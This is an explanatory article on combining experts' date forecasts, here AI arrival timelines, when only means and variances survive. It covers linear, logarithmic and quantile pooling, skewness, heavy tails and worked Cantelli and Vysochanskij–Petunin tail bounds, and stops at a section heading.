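# Fitting distributions to expert forecasts from means and variances, and what happens to the tails

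## What does a forecast of a date contain, and what do a mean and a variance keep?

A forecast of a date is an estimate of when an event will happen, such as the opening of a bridge, the approval of a drug, or the arrival of a machine that can do any office job. Because the date is uncertain, a careful forecaster gives a probability distribution, which spreads a total probability of 100% over the possible dates. People who have to act on forecasts often ask several experts and want to combine their answers into a single distribution, called the pooled distribution. Pooling is fairly easy when the experts provide their whole distributions, but often they provide only a mean and a variance, and somebody else has to guess the rest. Many distributions have the same mean and variance, and they can differ greatly in the probability that the event happens very late.

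The arrival time, T, is the number of years from the day of the forecast until the event happens.

### One forecast, read in several ways

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, publishes probability distributions for when AI will reach several levels of ability. The philosopher Toby Ord reproduced one of them in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. It shows when Kokotajlo expects AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work, and it illustrates most of the basic vocabulary.

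The *density* at a given date is the height of the curve there, measured in probability per year. Ord split Kokotajlo's probability by US presidential term, which gives a rough density. The term ending in January 2029 has 28% over a little less than three years, or about 10% a year. The next term has 35% (about 9% a year), the one after it has 13% (about 3% a year), and the remaining 24% falls later. The *mode* is the date when the density peaks, here 2028.

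The *cumulative distribution*, F(t), is the probability that the event has happened by time t, found by adding up the density from the start to t. At Kokotajlo's mode, it is only 27%. A *quantile* is the date at which F(t) reaches a given probability. Kokotajlo's 10% quantile is 2027, about a year after Ord's essay. His 50% quantile, the *median*, is 2030, and his 90% quantile is somewhere after 2050. His 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. A *tail probability* is the probability that the event has not happened by some large t, which is 1 − F(t). Kokotajlo's tail probability at 25 years is 10%.

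These figures are lopsided, with the 10% quantile about three years before the median and the 90% quantile more than twenty years after it. A Gaussian (the symmetric bell curve) with the same median and 10% quantile would have its 90% quantile at about seven years and would leave practically no chance of a wait longer than 25 years.

The mode is the only visible feature of the curve, but Kokotajlo thinks it unlikely that the event will have happened by then. The median is a better summary of the forecast, but Ord points out that almost everyone would hear "4 years" as "between 3 and 5 years". Based on the split by presidential term, that window holds only about a fifth of the probability, perhaps a little more. Ord suspects that part of the public disagreement about AI comes from people describing different parts of curves that overlap a good deal. Ord's own distribution, for AI powerful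 enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and to double the pace of science and technology, has the same shape on a larger scale, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

News outlets have confused the mode of a forecast with its median. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, when his median was 2028. By January 2026 his median was December 2030. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several outlets compared the old mode, 2027, with the new median or with a third figure, the date that the group's simulation model produces when every parameter is set to its median. That date can differ considerably from the median of the dates that the model produces when the parameters vary. Starting from 2027 instead of 2028 overstates how far the forecast slipped.

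Kokotajlo's curve also dates from early 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that by April his median date for this milestone had shifted about a year and a half earlier. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, gave a 35–65% chance that such AI arrives before 2028. The earlier curve still illustrates skew.

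A forecast also includes the conditions it assumes, and these can change while the name of the event stays the same. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, though some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none. If one forecaster leaves out government intervention and another allows for it, an average of their distributions mixes the answers to two different questions, however carefully the curves are fitted.

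### Mean, variance and skewness

The figures for Kokotajlo's forecast include neither a mean nor a variance. The *mean* is the average of the possible arrival times, each weighted by its probability. The *variance* is the weighted average of the squared distances from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in years. Statisticians call the expected values of T, T², T³ and so on the moments of the distribution. The first two determine the mean and the variance.

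Two forecasts can have the same mean and variance but give different chances of a long wait. For example, a crude forecast might allow only two dates, with an 80% chance of arrival at 3.5 years and a 20% chance at 11 years. Its mean is 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 11 = 5 years. Its variance is 0.8 × 1.5² + 0.2 × 6² = 9, so its standard deviation is 3 years. A second forecast, with a 50% chance at 2 years and a 50% chance at 8, also has a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 3, but it gives no chance of a wait longer than ten years, compared with 20% in the first.

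*Skewness* distinguishes the two forecasts. It is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign of each difference and magnifies the large ones, so a long right tail makes the result positive. The first forecast has a skewness of 1.5, and the second has a skewness of zero because it is symmetric. Someone who receives only "mean 5, standard deviation 3" can't tell whether the forecaster had the first distribution in mind, the second, or some other one.

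Quantiles also lose information, but not the same information as a mean and variance. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog post, gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The first two dates are seven years apart and the last two are eleven, which suggests a skew to the right. The dates don't determine a mean, because the last quarter of the probability could lie anywhere after 2045. Kokotajlo's forecast also leaves its final 10% unspecified. If that 10% lies on average 50 years away, it adds 5 years to the mean; if the average is 500 years, it adds 50. The median is 2030 in both cases. The mean of a skewed forecast therefore depends heavily on the part of the curve the forecaster probably thought about least, and the variance depends on it even more because it uses squared distances.

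Some forecasters also assign a positive probability to the event never happening. F(t) then levels off below 100%, and the mean of the whole forecast is infinite. A finite mean in a table either comes from a forecaster who set this probability to zero or covers only the cases in which the event happens. The table should specify which, because the probability that the event never happens can make up most of the tail.

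### What makes a tail heavy

Skewness summarizes a whole curve in one number, but for very late dates it is more useful to know how fast the tail probability (the chance of a wait longer than t) falls as t grows. The comparison below uses four standard distributions to show the range of these rates, each with a 10% chance of a wait longer than 20 years. The Gaussian and the lognormal (the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is Gaussian) both have a median of 8 years, and the power law has a tail proportional to 1/t³.

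| Distribution | Beyond 20 years | Beyond 40 years | Beyond 80 years | How the tail shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10% | 0.03% | under 1 in 100 trillion | like exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation |
| Exponential | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | by the same factor in every further year |
| Lognormal | 10% | 1.2% | 0.06% | by a factor that creeps towards 1 as the years pass |
| Power law | 10% | 1.25% | 0.16% | by the same factor at every doubling of t, here 8 |

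If an event has a constant chance of happening in each year, given that it hasn't happened yet, its arrival time is exponential, so having waited 40 years doesn't change the chance that it happens in the next 20. A *heavy tail* is a right tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Lognormal and power-law tails are heavy by this definition, but Gaussian tails are not. (Some writers use "heavy" only for distributions with infinite variance, which would exclude the lognormal and the power law in the table.) At 40 years the last three rows of the table are still close together, but at 80 years the power law's tail probability is about sixteen times the exponential's.

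Heavy tails can also make some moments infinite. A lognormal has finite moments of every order. A power law whose tail probability is proportional to 1/t³ has a finite mean and variance, but the expected value of T³ is infinite, so its skewness is undefined. Its mean and standard deviation can still look ordinary in a table.

Kokotajlo's forecast behaves like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range his figures cover. He puts 72% of the probability after January 2029, including 35 percentage points in the following four years. That is a chance of about 15% a year, given that the event has not yet happened. The yearly chance falls to about 10% over the next four years and about 6% from 2037 to around 2051, whereas under an exponential distribution it would stay constant. Strictly, whether the tail is heavy depends on the last 10% of the probability, and the figures don't show its shape.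 Still, a yearly chance that falls as the wait lengthens is typical of heavy-tailed forecasts, and there are good reasons for forecasts of dates to look like this.

### Three forecasters and two numbers each

Readers often get only a mean and a variance, even though these lose so much information, mostly because of ordinary habits. A journal table has one column for the mean and one for the standard deviation, and no room for a curve. A simulation that draws a million arrival times can keep running totals of the draws and their squares, calculate the mean and variance from those, and discard the draws. Survey organisers who have promised anonymity may hold back individual curves in case somebody recognises a respondent. Some statistical models accept only a mean and a variance because their designers built them on Gaussians, which those two numbers specify completely. For example, the Kalman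 filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy readings, takes in and passes on means and variances in its usual form.

Suppose, then, that three invented forecasters, A, B and C, have each given a distribution for the arrival time of the same event, and that only this much has survived:

| Forecaster | Mean (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Variance | Coefficient of variation |
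|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 9 | 0.60 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 64 | 0.67 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 900 | 0.75 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it measures spread relative to the length of the expected wait. The three forecasts have fairly similar coefficients. C's forecast is roughly A's on a scale eight times as long, with somewhat more spread relative to its mean. Real forecasters can differ in much the same way. Ord compared the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and found three curves of the same kind of shape, "just stretched differently". A's forecast has the same mean and standard deviation as both two-date forecasts above, although one of those gives a 20% chance of a wait beyond ten years and the other gives no such chance.

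There are three common ways to combine distributions:

- The linear pool, also called a mixture, is the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities at each date, so three equally weighted forecasters who give 90%, 60% and 30% for arrival within ten years yield a pooled 60%.
- The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities together, each raised to the power of its forecaster's weight, and rescales the product to a total of 100%; densities of 8%, 4% and 2% a year with equal weights give 4% before the rescaling.
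- Quantile averaging takes the average of the years that the forecasters give for the same cumulative probability, so medians of 4, 10 and 31 years make a pooled median of 15.

Ord suggested a linear pool for the three real forecasters, and thought one "could do a lot worse" than a mixture of their views. The AI Futures Project used a linear pool in August 2026. Each of its forecasters put weights on three methods of predicting when AI will automate coding, and the model combined the results as a weighted mixture. In an earlier review of timeline forecasts, staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also judged how much weight each published model deserved.

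A, B and C each have a weight of one third. The task is to recover their linear pool, especially its tail, for example the chance that the event takes more than a hundred years. If we had the full curves, we could read the probability of more than a hundred years off each one and average the three, but the table doesn't contain these probabilities.

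## What do the individual means and variances settle about the pooled distribution?

The means and variances in the table for A, B and C determine the exact mean and variance of their linear pool, whatever the shapes of the three distributions. Drawing a date from the pool means picking one of the three forecasters at random and then drawing a date from that forecaster's distribution. Over many draws, a third of the dates come from each forecaster. A's dates average 5 years, B's average 12 and C's average 40, so the pool's mean is (5 + 12 + 40)/3 = 19 years.

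The variance takes one more step. The pool's variance measures squared distances from 19, but each forecaster's variance measures squared distances from that forecaster's own mean. Write M for the pooled mean, and let T be a date drawn from the distribution of forecaster i, who has mean mᵢ, standard deviation sᵢ and weight wᵢ. The distance from T to M splits in two:

T − M = (T − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − M)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three terms. Averaged over forecaster i's distribution, the square of the first bracket is sᵢ², and the square of the second is a constant. The cross term vanishes because T − mᵢ averages zero. So forecaster i's dates lie at an average squared distance of sᵢ² + (mᵢ − M)² from the pooled mean, and the pool's variance is the weighted average of these:

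V = Σ wᵢsᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − M)²

In words, this is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means.

| Forecaster | Variance | Distance of mean from 19 | Distance squared | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −14 | 196 | 205 |
| B | 64 | −7 | 49 | 113 |
| C | 900 | +21 | 441 | 1,341 |
| Average | 324.3 | 0 | 228.7 | 553 |

The pool has a variance of 553 and a standard deviation of 23.5 years. C alone supplies about four fifths of the variance.

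The derivation didn't depend on the shapes of the forecasters' distributions, as a simple example shows. Suppose each forecaster gave only two equally likely dates: 2 or 8 years for A, 4 or 20 for B, and 10 or 70 for C. These have the means and standard deviations in the table. Pooling them gives six equally likely dates, again with mean 19 and variance 553. Three smooth distributions with the means and standard deviations in the table would give the same pooled mean and variance.

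The formulas need finite means and variances. If C's tail probability shrank like 1/t², C would have a finite mean but an infinite variance, and so would the pool. The means must also cover the same cases. Suppose C gives the event a 50% probability of never happening, and the 40 years in the table describe only the other 50%. Among the cases in which the event happens, C then gets half the weight of A or B, and the pooled mean is 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 12 + 0.2 × 40 = 14.8 years instead of 19.

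### Disagreement and uncertainty

The average variance, 324.3, reflects how unsure the individual forecasters are. The variance of the means, 228.7, reflects how much they disagree with one another and makes up 41% of the total variance. Wallis (2005), in *Combining Density and Interval Forecasts*, proposed the mixture as the statistical model for combined forecasts and described its implications for measuring uncertainty and disagreement. Wallis notes in a later review that the economist Victor Zarnowitz was already publishing averages of forecasters' histograms for inflation and economic growth in 1969.

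A common shortcut is to collect one best guess from each expert and treat the spread of the guesses as the group's uncertainty. This omits the average of the experts' own variances, 324.3. For A, B and C, the standard deviation of the three means is 15.1 years, against 23.5 for the pool. A spreadsheet's default formula, which divides by one less than the number of forecasters, gives 18.5 years, which is closer to the pooled value only by accident. Some people then divide the 18.5 by the square root of the number of experts to get a standard error, here 10.7 years. That figure estimates how precisely three answers determine the average opinion of a larger population of experts, and has little to do with when the event will happen.

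The shortcut fails worst when the experts agree. If three forecasters all report a mean of 19 years and a standard deviation of 30, their means do not differ, but the pooled distribution still has a standard deviation of 30 years.

Some economic surveys ask the same people for both a point forecast and a set of probabilities, so economists can check whether the spread of point forecasts is a good measure of uncertainty. In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) compared the two for inflation and the growth of US gross national product. On average, the point forecasts agreed closely with the means of the probability distributions, but the spread of the point forecasts across respondents tended to understate the uncertainty in their probabilities.

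Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, split forecast errors into shocks that hit everyone's forecast and errors peculiar to each forecaster. The uncertainty of the group then equals the disagreement among its members plus the variability they expect from future common shocks. Disagreement is therefore a fair proxy for uncertainty only when the environment is stable, and its reliability also depends on how far ahead people are forecasting. They found support for this in the density forecasts of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running US survey. Inflation forecasts usually look a year or two ahead. An event that may be forty years off leaves far more time for wars, recessions and discoveries that no forecaster can foresee, so there is even less reason to expect the disagreement among best guesses to match the total uncertainty.

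### Three symmetric forecasts make a skewed pool

The same split of the distance, cubed instead of squared, gives the pool's third central moment, the numerator of the skewness:

third central moment = Σ wᵢkᵢ + 3 Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − M)sᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − M)³

Here kᵢ is forecaster i's own third central moment, which equals their skewness times sᵢ³. The first sum can't be computed from the table, but the other two can, because they require only means and variances.

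For A, B and C, the second sum, including its factor of 3, is 18,326, and the third is 2,058. If all three forecasts are symmetric, every kᵢ is zero and the total is 20,384. Dividing this by about 13,004, the cube of the pool's standard deviation, gives a skewness of 1.57. In the six-date pool, each forecaster's pair of dates is symmetric, but the combined dates, 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 70, are skewed because 70 is far later than the rest.

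About 90% of that skewness comes from the second sum, which is large because the forecaster with the latest mean is also the least certain. If all three forecasters had the same standard deviation, 18.0, the pool's mean and variance would still be 19 and 553, but the second sum would be zero and the skewness would fall to 0.16. So when forecasters who expect a longer wait are also less certain, the pool will be right-skewed even if each forecast is symmetric.

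The individual skewnesses still matter, but in the example only one of them matters much:

pool's skewness ≈ 1.57 + 0.69 × C's skewness + 0.013 × B's + 0.0007 × A's

If all three forecasts are lognormal, C's skewness is about 2.7 and the pool's is about 3.4, more than twice the figure for symmetric forecasts. If C has a power-law tail heavy enough to make its third moment infinite, the pool's third moment is also infinite.

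The pool's skewness has a lower limit because an arrival time can't be negative. The most left-skewed forecast that C could have made with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 30 is a 36% chance that the event happens immediately and a 64% chance that it happens after 62.5 years, which has a skewness of −0.58. If A's and B's forecasts are also as left-skewed as their means and variances allow, the pool's skewness is still 1.15. The six numbers in the table therefore show that the pool is right-skewed, but they set no upper limit on its skewness and don't determine how much of the probability lies in the far tail.

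Replacing each forecast with a Gaussian before pooling discards the skewness of the individual forecasts. *Combining Forecasts*, a paper on the UK government's publications site, describes fitting a normal distribution to each forecast and mixing the results with equal weights, and mentions the skew-normal as a more flexible replacement. If the fitted curves have the right means and variances, the mixture also has the right mean and variance, and it keeps the skewness that comes from differences between forecasters. In the example, the mixture's skewness would be 1.57 whether the true value was 1.57 or 3.4.

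### Logarithmic pooling and quantile averaging

The other two ways of combining forecasts give very different answers from the same table. With Gaussian forecasts both have simple formulas. (A Gaussian is a poor model of an arrival time, and here it puts between 5% and 9% of each forecaster's probability before today, but it makes the comparison easy to follow.)

A logarithmic pool of Gaussians is another Gaussian. With equal starting weights, its mean is the average of the forecasters' means, each weighted by one over that forecaster's variance. A's variance is 9 and C's is 900, so A gets 87% of the weight, B gets 12% and C gets under 1%. The pooled mean is 6.2 years and the standard deviation is 4.8 years. Because the rule treats a narrow distribution as strong evidence, C's mean of 40 years has little effect on the pooled mean, even though it lies seven pooled standard deviations above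 it.

Quantile averaging of Gaussians also gives a Gaussian, with the average of the means and the average of the standard deviations. Here the mean is 19 years and the standard deviation is (3 + 8 + 30)/3 = 13.7 years. Under both rules, the width doesn't depend on how far apart the experts' means are. If C's mean moved from 40 years to 400 and its standard deviation stayed at 30, the pooled standard deviations under the two rules would still be 4.8 and 13.7 years, whereas the linear pool's would rise to about 185.

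Changing the shape of the forecasts while holding the table fixed shows what each rule needs to know:

| Rule | Gaussian forecasts: mean, standard deviation | Lognormal forecasts: mean, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 19, 23.5 | 19, 23.5 |
| Logarithmic pool | 6.2, 4.8 | 11.8, 7.8 |
| Quantile averaging | 19, 13.7 | 19, 13.7 |

The logarithmic pool's mean nearly doubles, and the pool can even fail to exist. The weighted product of the densities can be rescaled to total 100% only if its total is finite and above zero. De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2018), in *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions*, prove that the total is always finite, but it is above zero only if there are some dates that every forecaster considers possible. The two-date versions of A, B and C fit the table perfectly but have no date in common, so their product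 is zero everywhere and they have no logarithmic pool.

Quantile averaging is much less sensitive. The pooled mean is always the average of the forecasts' means, and the pooled standard deviation can't exceed the average of their standard deviations. It reaches that maximum when all the forecasts are stretched and shifted copies of one shape. The three lognormals are close enough to this that their pooled standard deviation equals the maximum after rounding. Forecasts with different shapes give a smaller standard deviation. For example, if A and B keep their symmetric pairs of dates and C has an 80% chance at 25 years and a 20% chance at 100, which again has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 30, the pooled standard deviation is 12.3.

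Convenience is a weak reason to choose a pooling rule, but there are other reasons to choose the linear pool. The probability it gives an event depends only on the probabilities the forecasters gave that event. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021), when there are more than two possible outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that has this property and also leaves a unanimous forecast unchanged.

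The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, which the linear pool lacks. Updating on new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Suppose three forecasters give 90%, 60% and 30% for arrival within ten years, and ten years pass without it. Someone who pooled the forecasts linearly with equal weights at the start should now shift the weights to about 8%, 33% and 58%, favouring the forecasters who gave this outcome a higher probability. Someone who let each forecaster update first and then pooled with equal weights would still give each a third.

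Neyman and Roughgarden also connect pooling to scoring rules, which are formulas that reward forecasters for honest probabilities. They match the linear pool to the quadratic rule and the logarithmic pool to the logarithmic rule. The quadratic rule treats probabilities of 1% and 0.1% as nearly the same, while the logarithmic rule treats them as quite different, so the two pools handle rare events very differently. Suppose three forecasters give 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% for a very long wait. Linear pooling gives 3.4%, because the 10% forecast dominates the average. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.2%, because the two very low forecasts pull the result down much further. This is a reason to prefer the linear pool for preserving a single dissenter's tail, unless the dissenter is probably careless.

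### Is the linear pool too wide?

The most serious objection to the linear pool is that it exaggerates uncertainty when the forecasters are good. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved a general version of this in *Combining Predictive Distributions*.

Suppose a forecaster gives a cumulative distribution F for when an event will happen, and the event happens at time T. F(T) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by then. If the forecaster is well calibrated, F(T) will be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts, so it will be below 10% a tenth of the time and below 50% half the time. An even spread has a variance of 1/12, about 0.083. The variance is higher if the forecaster's curves are too narrow, because too many values fall near 0 and 1, and lower if the curves are too wide, because the values bunch in the middle.

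The linear pool's F(T) is the weighted average of the individual values. An average varies less than its most variable component unless the components are perfectly correlated. So if every forecaster's F(T) has a variance of 1/12 and the forecasters don't always give the same forecast, the pool's F(T) has a variance below 1/12, which means its distributions are too wide. Changing the weights doesn't fix this unless one forecaster gets all the weight.

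This is because averaging doesn't combine the forecasters' evidence. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove a similar result for point forecasts in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*. They give the example of several forecasters who each put 90% on an event after looking at different evidence. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the combined probability should be somewhat above 90%, but their average is still 90%.

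Gneiting and Ranjan measured the effect in a simulation. The outcome was a sum of five random quantities, and each of three forecasters knew one shared quantity and one private one. All three were calibrated by construction. On 500 test cases the linear pool's F(T) had a variance of 0.066, clearly below 0.083, and its typical standard deviation was 1.94, against 1.73 to 1.79 for the individuals. The linear pool still scored better than the best individual forecaster on the logarithmic rule, because its centre was better placed. A modified pool, which first narrowed each forecast around its own median by a factor c, scored better still, with c estimated at 0.78 from 500 earlier cases.

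Results on real data were mixed. For two-day-ahead forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, the best c was 0.77, and the narrower pool again beat the plain one. For daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, the best c was 0.94, and narrowing barely improved the pool. If the forecasts from A, B and C are symmetric, a c of 0.77 would reduce their pool's standard deviation from 23.5 to 20.5 years. The pool would stay wide because narrowing reduces the individual variances but not the disagreement between the means.

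Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, quantify the excess. On any question, the average squared error of the individual means equals the squared error of the pooled mean plus the disagreement, by the same algebra as before with the actual outcome in place of the pooled mean. If the forecasters' variances are right on average, the expected squared error of the pooled mean is therefore the average variance minus the expected disagreement. The linear pool's variance is the average variance plus the disagreement, so on average it is too high by twice the disagreement.

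They suggest a centred linear pool, which shifts every forecast distribution to the pooled mean before averaging and so removes disagreement from the variance. In the example, it would have a standard deviation of 18.0. They tested it on US inflation from 1976 to 2018 with two forecasting models. The centred pool scored significantly better than the ordinary one five quarters ahead and no differently one quarter ahead. Both models' own variances were too large, which favours any rule that narrows the result. With arrival times, the shift can put probability in the past. Moving C's two dates, 10 and 70, down by 21 years puts half of C's probability at eleven years ago.

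These results all assume that forecasters know how uncertain they are, and A, B and C probably don't. If the excess of twice the disagreement applied to them, the right variance would be 324.3 − 228.7 = 95.7, for a standard deviation of 9.8 years. But A claims a typical error of 3 years and C claims one of 30. The gap between two forecasts can't exceed the sum of their errors, so forecasters with those typical errors should typically be no more than 33 years apart. A and C are 35 years apart, which could be bad luck on one question, but if such gaps were normal for them, at least one must be overconfident.

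Gneiting and Ranjan note that the linear pool's extra width can be an advantage when experts are overconfident, meaning that their individual curves are too narrow. They think this helps explain why the pool has worked so well in practice, and they call c = 1, the plain linear pool, a useful choice for such experts. Knüppel and Krüger agree that the pool's excess width shrinks, and may even become a shortfall, if the individual variances are too small.

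Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2022), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Homogeneity*, defend the extra width on other grounds. They argue that a policymaker with several expert forecasts should take the uncertainty of the combined forecast to be that of a typical forecaster drawn at random from the group, which includes the disagreement between forecasters. This is the same two-step draw that produced the 553. Their argument suits someone who can't tell whether A or C has the better model of the world. It is weaker when the forecasters hold different evidence that a single analyst could combine.

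A track record would help decide between these cases, because it would show how often each forecaster's intervals contained the outcome and let us estimate c. Gneiting and Ranjan had hundreds of past outcomes for temperatures and thousands for share prices. They suggest that the plain linear pool may be the best choice, despite its faults, when such data are scarce. An event that happens only once, such as the arrival of advanced AI, has no past outcomes, and forecasters' records on other questions are at best an indirect guide to how wide their curves should be on this one.

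## How much can the tail vary when the means and variances are fixed?

The pool of A, B and C has a mean of 19 years and a variance of 553, but its tail also depends on the shapes of the three forecasts. The chance of a wait of 100 years or more can be anything from zero to 7.0%. The calculation behind these limits also shows which extra facts about a forecast would narrow the range.

### Cantelli's inequality

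C's forecast has a mean of 40 years and a standard deviation of 30, so it can give at most a 20% chance to a wait of 100 years or more. This limit comes from averaging ((T − 25)/75)², where T is the wait in years. That quantity is never negative, and it is at least 1 when T is 100 or more, so its average can't be smaller than the probability that T is at least 100. The average depends only on C's mean and variance. As with the pooled variance, the average squared distance from 25 is the variance plus the squared distance from 25 to the mean, which is 900 + 15² = 1,125. Dividing by 75² gives 0.2.

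The same argument works for any mean m, standard deviation s and distance a beyond the mean. It gives a one-sided inequality that Cantelli published in 1928:

P(T ≥ m + a) ≤ s²/(s² + a²)

Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, prove it in one line. Write D for T − m, and let

q = ((aD + s²)/(a² + s²))²

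q is never negative, and it is at least 1 when D is at least a. So P(D ≥ a) is at most the average of q. Since D averages zero and D² averages s², the average of q is (a²s² + s⁴)/(a² + s²)², which simplifies to s²/(s² + a²).

This is the lowest ceiling that the mean and variance alone can give, because one distribution reaches it. The two sides are equal only if q is 1 at every possible date from m + a onwards and 0 at every possible earlier date. That leaves only two possible dates, m + a with probability s²/(s² + a²) and m − s²/a with the remaining probability. For C and a wait of 100 years, this is a 20% chance of 100 years and an 80% chance of 25 years, the same lopsided forecast as in the quantile-averaging example.

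The tail can also be empty. In the pool of six equally likely dates, the latest date is 70 years. *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory* (Bertsimas and Popescu, 1999) shows that the lower bound on the tail probability is zero at every date beyond the mean, although a forecast may only be able to approach it. For example, C could put 99.99% on 39.7 years and 0.01% on about 3,040 years. The mean is still 40 and the standard deviation still 30, but the chance of waiting more than 41 years is 0.01%.

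### Bounding before or after pooling

Cantelli's inequality applies to the pool as well as to each forecaster. The pool has a mean of 19 years and a variance of 553, so its probability of 100 years or more is at most 553/(553 + 81²) = 7.8%. Bounding each forecaster's probability separately and then averaging gives a tighter upper bound.

| | 100 years or more | 200 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for A | 0.1% | 0.02% |
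| Ceiling for B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Ceiling for C | 20% | 3.4% |
| Average of the three | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| Ceiling from the pooled mean and variance | 7.8% | 1.7% |

The average is the lowest valid ceiling for the linear pool, because all three forecasters could be at their extremes at once. The pool can't reach 7.8%. The only pooled distribution that would has 92% of its probability at 12.2 years and the rest at 100, and A's mean of 5 years is below both values, so A can't have contributed a third of it. Merging the six numbers into a pooled mean and variance before bounding the tail discards the information that A's dates are mostly early, which raises the ceiling at 200 years by more than a third.

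No single distribution reaches the ceiling at every date. The pool with a 7.0% chance of waiting 100 years or more puts all of that 7.0% at exactly 100 years. The ceilings fall roughly like 1/t² at late dates, so a distribution that matched them at every late date would have infinite variance.

These calculations allow T to be negative. This makes no difference at 100 or 200 years, because all the extreme dates there are positive, but it matters closer to the mean. Cantelli's ceiling for C at 50 years is 90%, but a forecast could reach it only by giving some probability to a date 50 years in the past. If past dates are excluded, Markov's inequality lowers the ceiling to the mean divided by the date, 40/50 = 80%. The inequality holds because a probability p of waiting at least 50 years adds at least 50p to the mean.

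### The general method

Suppose C's probability for each year is an unknown. None of the probabilities can be negative, and they must satisfy three equations: they add up to 1, the average year is 40, and the average squared year is 1,600 + 900 = 2,500. We want the largest possible total probability from year 100 onwards. That total and the equations are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. If time is continuous, there are infinitely many unknowns, but the method is the same.

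Every linear programme has a dual, a second linear programme with one unknown for each equation in the first. Here the dual has three unknowns, which are the coefficients of a curve, y₀ + y₁T + y₂T². The curve must be at least 1 from year 100 onwards and at least 0 everywhere else. Its average, y₀ + 40y₁ + 2,500y₂, is a ceiling on C's tail probability, for the reason given above. Solving the dual means finding the curve with the lowest average. That curve is ((T − 25)/75)².

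If a distribution and a curve give the same number, both must be optimal. The distribution can then have probability only where the curve equals 1 (from year 100 onwards) or 0 (before then). *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2020) works through both problems for forecasts with a known average absolute distance from the mean instead of a known variance. It also cites a theorem which implies that three equations never require more than three dates, which is why the extreme forecasts put probability on so few dates.

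According to Bertsimas and Popescu, Chebyshev posed the problem of bounding probabilities from moments in 1874, his student Markov solved it ten years later, and Isii and Karlin independently connected it to duality in 1960. Smith applied the method to decision analysis in *Generalized Chebychev Inequalities* (1995). In Smith's framework, both the known facts and the quantity to be bounded can be expected values of many different functions. The known facts can include a quantile, because a probability is the expected value of a function that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If C added only that there was a 10% chance of a wait longer than 75 years, the upper bound on C's probability of a wait longer than 100 years would fall from 20% to 10%.

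With several moments, the hard part is ensuring that the curve satisfies its inequalities at every date. Bertsimas and Popescu use the fact that a polynomial in one variable that is never negative can be written as a sum of squares. This replaces infinitely many inequalities with conditions on a few matrices, so standard software can find the best bound efficiently.

### Forecasts with a single peak

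Most people who draw a forecast draw a single peak. A distribution has a single peak if its density rises up to the mode and falls after it, with a spike allowed at the mode. This excludes C's two-date forecast, because a separate lump at 100 years would be a second peak. Any probability beyond 100 years must now be part of a slope that starts at the peak.

Suppose C's peak is at 25 years, and C spreads a probability p evenly over the c years after it, leaving the rest at the peak. The average squared distance from 25 years is pc²/3, and it must equal 1,125, so p = 3,375/c². The share of p that falls beyond 100 years is 1 − 75/c. The product of the two is largest when c = 112.5, which puts 27% of the probability in the slab and a third of that beyond 100 years, or 8.9%. C's mean is still 40 years. This is exactly 4/9 of the earlier 20%, and Ion and colleagues prove that no other single-peaked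 forecast does better. In general,

P(T ≥ m + a) ≤ (4/9) × s²/(s² + a²)

whenever a is at least about 1.29 standard deviations. This is the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality. It lowers the pool's ceilings to 3.1% at 100 years and 0.5% at 200. The assumption has to hold for each forecast separately, because a pool of three single-peaked forecasts can have three peaks.

The lowest possible tail probability is still zero. C could give a 15% chance that the event happens immediately and spread the other 85% evenly over the next 94 years. That forecast has a single peak and the right mean and standard deviation, and it gives no chance of a wait of 100 years.

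### Skewness, kurtosis and a latest date

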